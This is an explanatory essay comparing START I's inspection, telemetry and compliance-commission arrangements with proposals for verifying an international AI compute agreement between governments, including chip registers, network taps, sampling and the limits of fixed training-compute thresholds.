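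The United States relied on national technical means for everything else. Inspections made it risky to hide extra missiles at declared bases, so a cheater would have had to build a separate hidden base, at greater cost. The Congressional Research Service points out that a satellite image of even one missile outside a declared site would have raised questions about a violation. The United States could then have taken the matter to the joint commission, but it had no automatic right to inspect the site.

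Unlike a picture of a hidden missile, a picture of a hidden data center may prove nothing. Many large buildings have heavy cooling equipment and a strong power supply, and chips are legal in most of them. Daley counts data centers and their power sources among the more visible things an agreement could monitor, which is true of the largest. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need up to 70 megawatts before cooling, which a power company would notice. A thousand need up to 0.7 megawatts, which could pass for the demand of an ordinary factory. A government could also put a secret site on a military base with its own generators. To find smaller sites, intelligence agencies would have to rely more on informants, sales records and intercepted messages.

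In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari propose a global monitoring network that would combine data on power grids, chip exports and cloud use. A suspicious pattern would automatically trigger an inspection. They want the trigger to be automatic because countries have tended not to demand special inspections when a great power protects the suspected violator. An automatic trigger would give inspectors a stronger right than START I did. But the governments under inspection would supply much of the data, and a site that runs on its own generators with smuggled chips might not show up in it.

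START also banned interference with the other side's satellites and most concealment from them. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found 10 clauses against interference and 7 against concealment in the treaties they studied, all in bilateral agreements, so a worldwide AI treaty with such clauses would be new. Its negotiators would also have to define concealment for data centers, since every data center has a roof and START still allowed shelters for missiles.

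### Suspending inspections in a crisis

START also let either country suspend most of these checks. Under Article XIV, a country could begin an "operational dispersal", in which it moved its mobile missiles, submarines and bombers away from their usual bases. This was apparently meant to protect them in a crisis, when a government that feared an attack would not want foreign inspectors recording where its missiles had gone. During the dispersal, the country could refuse inspections and requests to display weapons, stop destroying weapons, and withhold nearly all notifications except those of missile launches. START did not limit how often a country could disperse its weapons or for how long. After the dispersal ended, notifications had to resume within three days, and the right to inspect returned after four. The other country could make up to two extra requests for displays in the following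 month.

This large exemption was tolerable for missiles because a country could not build many new ones in a few weeks, and any it brought out of hiding would still be there for satellites and inspectors to find later.

A government might want the same right to send inspectors away in an AI agreement, for instance if it feared that an enemy would use inspection records to attack its data centers. The exemption would be far more dangerous for AI. A large data center could finish a training run above the draft superintelligence agreement's limit within hours. Returning inspectors would find every chip in place, and the new model's weights might already be on a drive somewhere else. A safer clause could allow the exemption only if tamper-evident logs kept running or the government switched the chips off. Armed forces that relied on AI in a crisis would be unlikely to agree to switch them off.

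### Whose inspectors?

START's inspectors worked for the two governments. A US–China agreement could do the same, or it could use an international inspectorate like the IAEA's. Two analyses published by Uppsala University are relevant to this choice. Both came from a two-day research sprint in April 2026, in which about 60 arms control professionals, researchers and students worked with the university's treaty data, so the results are preliminary.

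Wan and colleagues scored the intensity of verification in 31 agreements from 0 to 100, using six variables: the number of mechanisms, the depth of access, the independence of inspectors, how automatically inspections happen, provisions for national technical means, and how much of a weapon's life cycle the checks cover. START I scored highest at 58.69, followed by New START at 56.84 and the INF Treaty at 53.74. They attributed the high scores to political symmetry, meaning that each superpower had as much reason and ability as the other to demand strict checks. The danger of the weapon explained less of the difference in scores. Treaties on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, but the Biological Weapons Convention scored only 18.82.

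The ranking is less certain than its decimals suggest. Wan and colleagues chose the weights, and gave the most weight to the number of mechanisms and the depth of access, two of START's strong points. New START came within two points of the top although it had far fewer types of inspection and no monitors at factory gates. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran doesn't fit the explanation from symmetry, since it ranks fourth, at 48.82, even though it involved several countries and placed nuclear limits only on Iran. The score also measures what a treaty provides for, which may differ from how well the checks worked.

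Andersson Sundén and colleagues analyzed 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. Bilateral treaties used the parties' own inspectors 95 percent of the time and inspectors from an international institution 4.9 percent of the time. Multilateral treaties used inspectors from an international institution 47.4 percent of the time. Two countries can inspect each other, but dozens would struggle to coordinate all the visits, and a violator would find it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as political. Andersson Sundén and colleagues therefore recommend a new organization for a multilateral AI treaty, modeled partly on the one that enforces the ban on chemical weapons. Their figures are good evidence of what governments have been willing to sign, but not of which kind of inspectorate catches more cheating.

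An agreement between the United States and China alone would not be very symmetrical. The United States has far more AI computing power, so equal inspection rights would reassure China less. If the United States had five million registered chips and China one million, a sample of the same size could rule out a 1 percent shortfall in each country. But 1 percent would be 50,000 chips in the United States and 10,000 in China, so China would have reason to ask for more inspections than it allowed. Daley raises a more basic difficulty. If a large lead in AI could bring a lasting advantage, the country in front would have little reason to accept monitoring that warned its rival, even by an international inspectorate.

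Private ownership of data centers is an argument against copying START I directly. The treaty's inspectors had to be citizens of the country that sent them, and they had much the same immunity as diplomats. The host could reject a proposed inspector only if it had charged, convicted or expelled that person. Two militaries agreed to these terms for their own bases. Under the same terms, an American cloud company would have to admit Chinese government inspectors to buildings full of its customers' data, and vice versa. Companies might prefer international staff, though those staff would also have home countries and would eventually work for other employers.

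Pay is a bigger problem for an international body. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put inspectors' salaries at the IAEA and the chemical weapons organization at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, compared with perhaps $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers at leading AI developers. National teams would face a similar gap, but they could borrow experts from their intelligence agencies. Some of the work, such as reading identifiers and sealing doors, does not require a machine-learning engineer, though judging whether a chip's records are genuine probably does.

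Daley's test case divides the work in a way that might suit a first US–China agreement. A secretariat run jointly by the two countries would receive records of chip use, compare them with chip inventories and ask for access when something looked wrong. National teams could still make the visits, so that each government saw the chips for itself. This arrangement would become harder to run as more countries joined, and Daley expects a real agreement to need the cooperation of other countries that host chips and cloud services. The case for a permanent international inspectorate would then be much stronger.

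## Missile flight-test data and checking what AI chips compute

Inspectors could count the re-entry vehicles on one missile on one day, but START I also depended on knowing what each type of missile could do. The parties learned this partly from telemetry, the measurements a missile broadcasts during a test flight. The nearest counterpart in an AI agreement would be workload verification, or checking what declared chips are computing.

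### What the parties had to reveal about a test

The Congressional Research Service explains that telemetry showed a missile's launch weight and throw-weight, how long its fuel burned, and how many times it maneuvered to release a re-entry vehicle. Each side could record the other's broadcasts unless the testing country encrypted them. SALT II, a 1979 arms control treaty, banned encryption only where it would impede verification, and let the testing country decide which data the other side needed.

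START removed most of that discretion. In almost every flight test of a long-range ballistic missile, the testing country had to broadcast all the measurements it took on board. It could not encrypt them, jam the signal, send it in a narrow beam, or store the data in a capsule for later recovery. The negotiators allowed a few exceptions, including a limited right to use capsules, but kept them narrow so that neither side could easily hide tests of a new or improved missile.

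The testing country also had to hand over its own tapes of the flight within 50 days, according to the Federation of American Scientists. It had 65 days to explain how to read them, including the format and encoding of the data. The US State Department's *Telemetry Protocol* required the country to identify any missing or poor parts of a recording and explain them where possible. The two countries also gave each other the machines to play the tapes, under *Annex 1 to the Telemetry Protocol*.

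The data helped each side check the limit on total throw-weight and the test-based warhead count for each new type of missile. A country might have tried to keep that count low by testing a powerful missile with only a few re-entry vehicles. To prevent this, START set a minimum for most new types. The treaty text, in a copy from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit organization, puts it at 40 percent of the missile's throw-weight divided by the weight of the lightest re-entry vehicle tested on it, rounded down. If a missile had a throw-weight of 2,000 kilograms and its lightest re-entry vehicle weighed 150, the calculation would be

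0.4 × 2,000 ÷ 150 ≈ 5.3.

The missile would count as carrying at least five warheads, even if its owner had only ever tested it with three.

### Why New START hardly needed telemetry

New START had no limit on throw-weight, and its inspectors counted actual warheads. US Defense Secretary Robert Gates said the United States did not need Russian telemetry to verify the treaty. The Union of Concerned Scientists adds that START had also used telemetry to check for tests of banned new types of missile, and New START had no such ban.

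Russia had strongly resisted sharing telemetry again. It was developing new missiles while the United States was only occasionally testing old ones, so Russia would have revealed more. To build confidence, the two sides agreed to exchange data from an equal number of launches, at most five a year each. American intelligence agencies had found the old exchanges useful, but the Congressional Research Service distinguishes between information that is useful and information needed to verify a particular limit.

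An AI agreement would also need different evidence for different limits. Inspectors could check a limit on the number of chips with a register and visits. To check a limit on the size of training runs, they would need to know how much computing went into each model. To enforce a ban on certain uses, a person or program would have to examine what people asked the model to do. Daley considers a more modest agreement, in which the United States and China would have to declare large training runs in advance but could still carry them out. Inspectors would then need to know how large a run was, but not necessarily what the model could do. Whatever the rule, the country doing more advanced training would reveal more, and might object as Russia did.

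### Six ways to check a workload

A missile under test already broadcasts its measurements, so START mainly had to stop the parties from hiding them. Most of the traffic inside a data center never leaves the building, so somebody would have to install equipment to record it. The raw data would also be far more sensitive than a telemetry tape, which showed how a missile performed but did not provide a working missile. A full recording of a training run could include the finished model, which a rival could copy and use.

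Baker and four coauthors set out six layers of verification in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*:

| Layer | What it would provide | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Logs that chips keep of their own activity | Suppliers may be untrustworthy, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips, to compare with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
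| Analog sensors | Power use and other readings, to check that the declared work accounts for all the computing | The analysis probably needs separate, trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programs | Reports from staff | A small, loyal group may keep quiet |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies between staff accounts | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Intercepted messages, informants and cyber operations | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

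Each layer should help answer four questions. Did the host do the computing it declared? Did that work follow the rules? Did the declared chips do anything else? Are there other large collections of chips? A cheater would exploit whichever question inspectors were least able to answer, so the whole system would be about as reliable as their answer to that question.

The scheme covers thousands of chips running for several months. According to the proposal, countries could probably evade the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. The other three layers could start sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work against a government determined to keep a secret.

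### Inside a monitored data center

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working draft from MIRI, describes in more detail how the network-tap layer might work between two hostile governments. The design is meant to fit existing data centers.

Suppose American chips are being monitored for China. A tap copies the traffic entering and leaving a group of perhaps a few hundred chips. It turns each batch of data into a hash, a short string that would change if the data changed but does not reveal the data. China receives only the hashes. The American operator keeps the original data and calculates the same hashes to check that the tap is sending nothing else.

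Later, China picks some of the hashes at random. The operator must feed the corresponding data into an isolated set of computers inside the data center, and fails the check if the data are missing or do not match the hashes. These computers repeat the calculation with the model and settings the operator declared, to test whether the result is the same. They then check whether the work was permitted, which might include using another AI model to assess its purpose.

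China would not trust American computers to do this, and the United States would not trust Chinese ones. Cankaya therefore proposes at least three small clusters, one trusted by each country and one by a third party. They would release a verdict only if their results matched, and the verdict would normally contain little more than which hashes had passed. A compromised computer could still leak one bit of information by producing a false mismatch, so the parties would have to limit the number of faults they tolerated.

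Inspectors can keep costs down by checking a random sample of a site's computing, as they can when checking the chips themselves. If a site with 100,000 H100s spent three hours of a month on a training run of 10²⁴ operations, the limit in the draft superintelligence agreement, the run would take up about 0.4 percent of the site's computing time that month. Around 720 random samples from the month would give a 95 percent chance of picking at least one from the banned run. Inspectors would still have to recognize that the sample came from a banned run, and by then someone might have copied the model.

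Small violations are harder to rule out when people are using a finished model. Cankaya gives the example of 200,000 chips answering about 17 billion requests a day. If inspectors checked 11,000 of those requests and found nothing wrong, they could be 95 percent confident that less than 0.028 percent of the day's requests broke the rules, but that could still be nearly five million requests.

### What works so far

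Several parts of this system exist. Stock exchanges already use network taps to record traffic, and Cankaya has exactly reproduced the output of a small language model, Qwen3 4B. The method closest to missile telemetry is one demonstrated by Hausenloy and Li, in which an AI inspector used chips' power use, temperature and similar readings to judge whether the chips were training a model or running one.

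Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a calculation is correct without revealing the private data behind it, might replace the isolated computers. Researchers produced one for a single pass through a 13-billion-parameter model in 803 seconds on one chip. At that speed, 100 chips could produce the 11,000 daily proofs in Cankaya's example. Cankaya estimates that each proof would take ten times as long for a model 100 times larger.

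Nobody has yet built the whole system. It needs a filter that strips hidden messages out of network traffic, and no one has made one in the simple, fixed hardware Cankaya wants. Engineers are still testing whether they can split the fastest optical signals without disrupting them. Nuclear researchers developed devices that measured a warhead's radiation and showed inspectors only whether it passed. But according to Cankaya, after three decades they had produced only the simplest electronics that both sides could trust. START offers little help here, because its inspectors mostly looked at objects and read tapes.

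Exact repetition is a particular problem for training, which most proposed compute limits cover. A commenter on Cankaya's draft argued that it would force developers to freeze or rebuild much of their software. Cankaya replied that many systems for running models already give repeatable results. The commenter accepted this for running models but not for training them.

False alarms may be an even harder problem. Cankaya's system is supposed to deter cheating because a single detection would expose a cheater, but that works only if the other side believes the alarm. If an AI inspector often mistakes legal work for banned work, a cheater can dismiss a real detection as another mistake. Cankaya wants the parties to test the system for typical errors and agree beforehand how to investigate an alarm, but leaves the investigation itself for later.

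### Why a fixed number worked better for missiles

Even perfect workload verification would not settle what an agreement should limit. START could attribute ten warheads to every SS-18 because the missile could lift only a limited weight. A country that wanted to add more warheads would normally test the new arrangement first, and the other side would have a good chance of noticing. The attributed number would therefore stay roughly right for the type, even if it was wrong for a particular missile.

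The number of operations in a training run says much less about the finished model, because the result also depends on the data and algorithms. If algorithms kept improving at the threefold yearly rate that Scher and colleagues cite, the fixed limit in their draft agreement would quickly become more permissive:

| Years after the limit begins | What 10²⁴ operations could achieve, in operations at the start | Limit needed to hold ability steady | H100s able to reach that limit in two years |
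|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10²⁴ | 1 × 10²⁴ | 16 |
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²³ | 5.3 |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²³ | 1.8 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²² | 0.6 |

START also used an inaccurate measure, as defenders of compute limits can fairly point out. But its rules let the United States deploy only about 18 percent more warheads than the limit, and both sides understood why. In the AI example, the error reaches 200 percent after one year and keeps growing.

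The parties could lower the limit on a schedule, as START did with its ceilings. This would work at first, but after about two and a half years, a single H100 could reach the reduced limit by running for two years or less (last column of the table). The parties would then have to monitor individual chips or accept that some people could exceed the limit in secret. If efficiency only doubled each year, this would happen after four years. To set the schedule, the parties would also have to predict the results of future research.

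Baker and coauthors accept that countries probably cannot keep AI below a fixed level of ability forever. They suggest using verification to watch the most advanced systems, so that governments can understand new abilities and prepare defenses before those abilities spread. This seems a more realistic purpose for a compute limit than capping AI ability permanently, though it helps only if the defenses are ready in time.

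### One chip, many uses

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* objects to the whole nuclear comparison because AI is a general-purpose technology. START did deal with one kind of dual use. Some bombers carried nuclear weapons and others did not, so the parties exhibited both kinds to show that inspectors could tell them apart. Exhibiting AI chips could not separate permitted from banned work, because the same chip can do both.

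One response is to limit only very large clusters, whatever they are used for. This is the closest an AI agreement could come to counting missiles, and it should work as long as the most dangerous models need such clusters, but it would also restrict a lot of harmless work. Another response is to ban particular uses, which would allow more of that work but require inspectors to judge what the computing is for. Cankaya considers a banned use of an approved model the hardest violation to catch.

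Another difficulty is that anyone with access to a finished model's weights can copy them without adding any chips, whereas a second SS-18 had to be built in a factory. The monitoring system could make copying harder. Cankaya hopes to limit hidden channels out of a data center to less than a few kilobits per second. At one kilobit per second, a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years to leak out. Someone could carry the model out on a storage drive much faster, so guards and searches would matter at least as much. These measures would not recover a copy taken before monitoring began.

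A developer might also spread a training run across several sites. Sixty-three clusters of 16 H100s contain just over 1,000 chips, but each is small enough to escape the draft agreement's monitoring rule. Slow connections would make them less efficient than one large cluster, though better training methods could reduce that disadvantage. For declared sites, a commenter suggested to Cankaya that inspectors could check that data sent from one data center arrived at another. Cankaya thought the amount of data and the long links would make this difficult, but expected future sites to be large enough for most training.

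A limit on training also does not cover capabilities gained afterward. A finished model can often solve harder problems if it has more time to reason or if many copies work together. Developers can also use its answers to train another model. Flying a missile does not increase the number of warheads it can carry, so START never needed a rule to cover gains made through use.

In the podcast episode *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. Verification is a practical reason to start at home, because most of the records would belong to private companies. Daley's proposed agreement relies on national laws that require these companies to keep tamper-evident logs. But a government may hesitate to impose domestic limits if it doubts that its rival will do the same, so the national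 and international efforts may have to proceed together.

### Changing the rules without a new treaty

The parties to START kept its technical rules up to date through the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, where they also settled questions about compliance. The US Department of Defense lists 55 agreements from the commission. Eight concerned telemetry, including the equipment for playing the tapes, and others dealt with radiation detectors, inspection aircraft and the size criteria for a new version of a Russian missile. If a missile had a fundamentally new kind of front section, the commission also had to agree on whether the 40-percent rule applied.

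An AI commission could use the same approach to approve new network taps, decide how to count a new chip or change the number of samples. Lowering the main compute limit would be harder. The ceilings on warheads and delivery vehicles don't appear in any of the titles on START's list. The closest is an agreement on the number of launchers at space-launch sites. START's commission also worked by agreement, and under the same rule a country that expected to lose from a lower compute limit could refuse it. The parties could avoid a yearly argument by writing automatic reductions into the original treaty, but the reductions would depend on the same uncertain predictions about algorithms.

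They would also have to agree on what the limit covers. Panda and McKeon call definitions and mechanics "really annoying (and critical)". The 2002 Moscow Treaty, for example, limited each side's deployed warheads but had no agreed definition of which warheads counted. According to the Congressional Research Service, each country declared its own number, and the other could not confirm it. An AI treaty would need to define a training run just as carefully. If a company trains a model, uses it to write practice problems for a second model, and trains the second model on the answers, the parties would have to decide whether that is one run or two, and whether the computing used to write the problems counts toward the limit.
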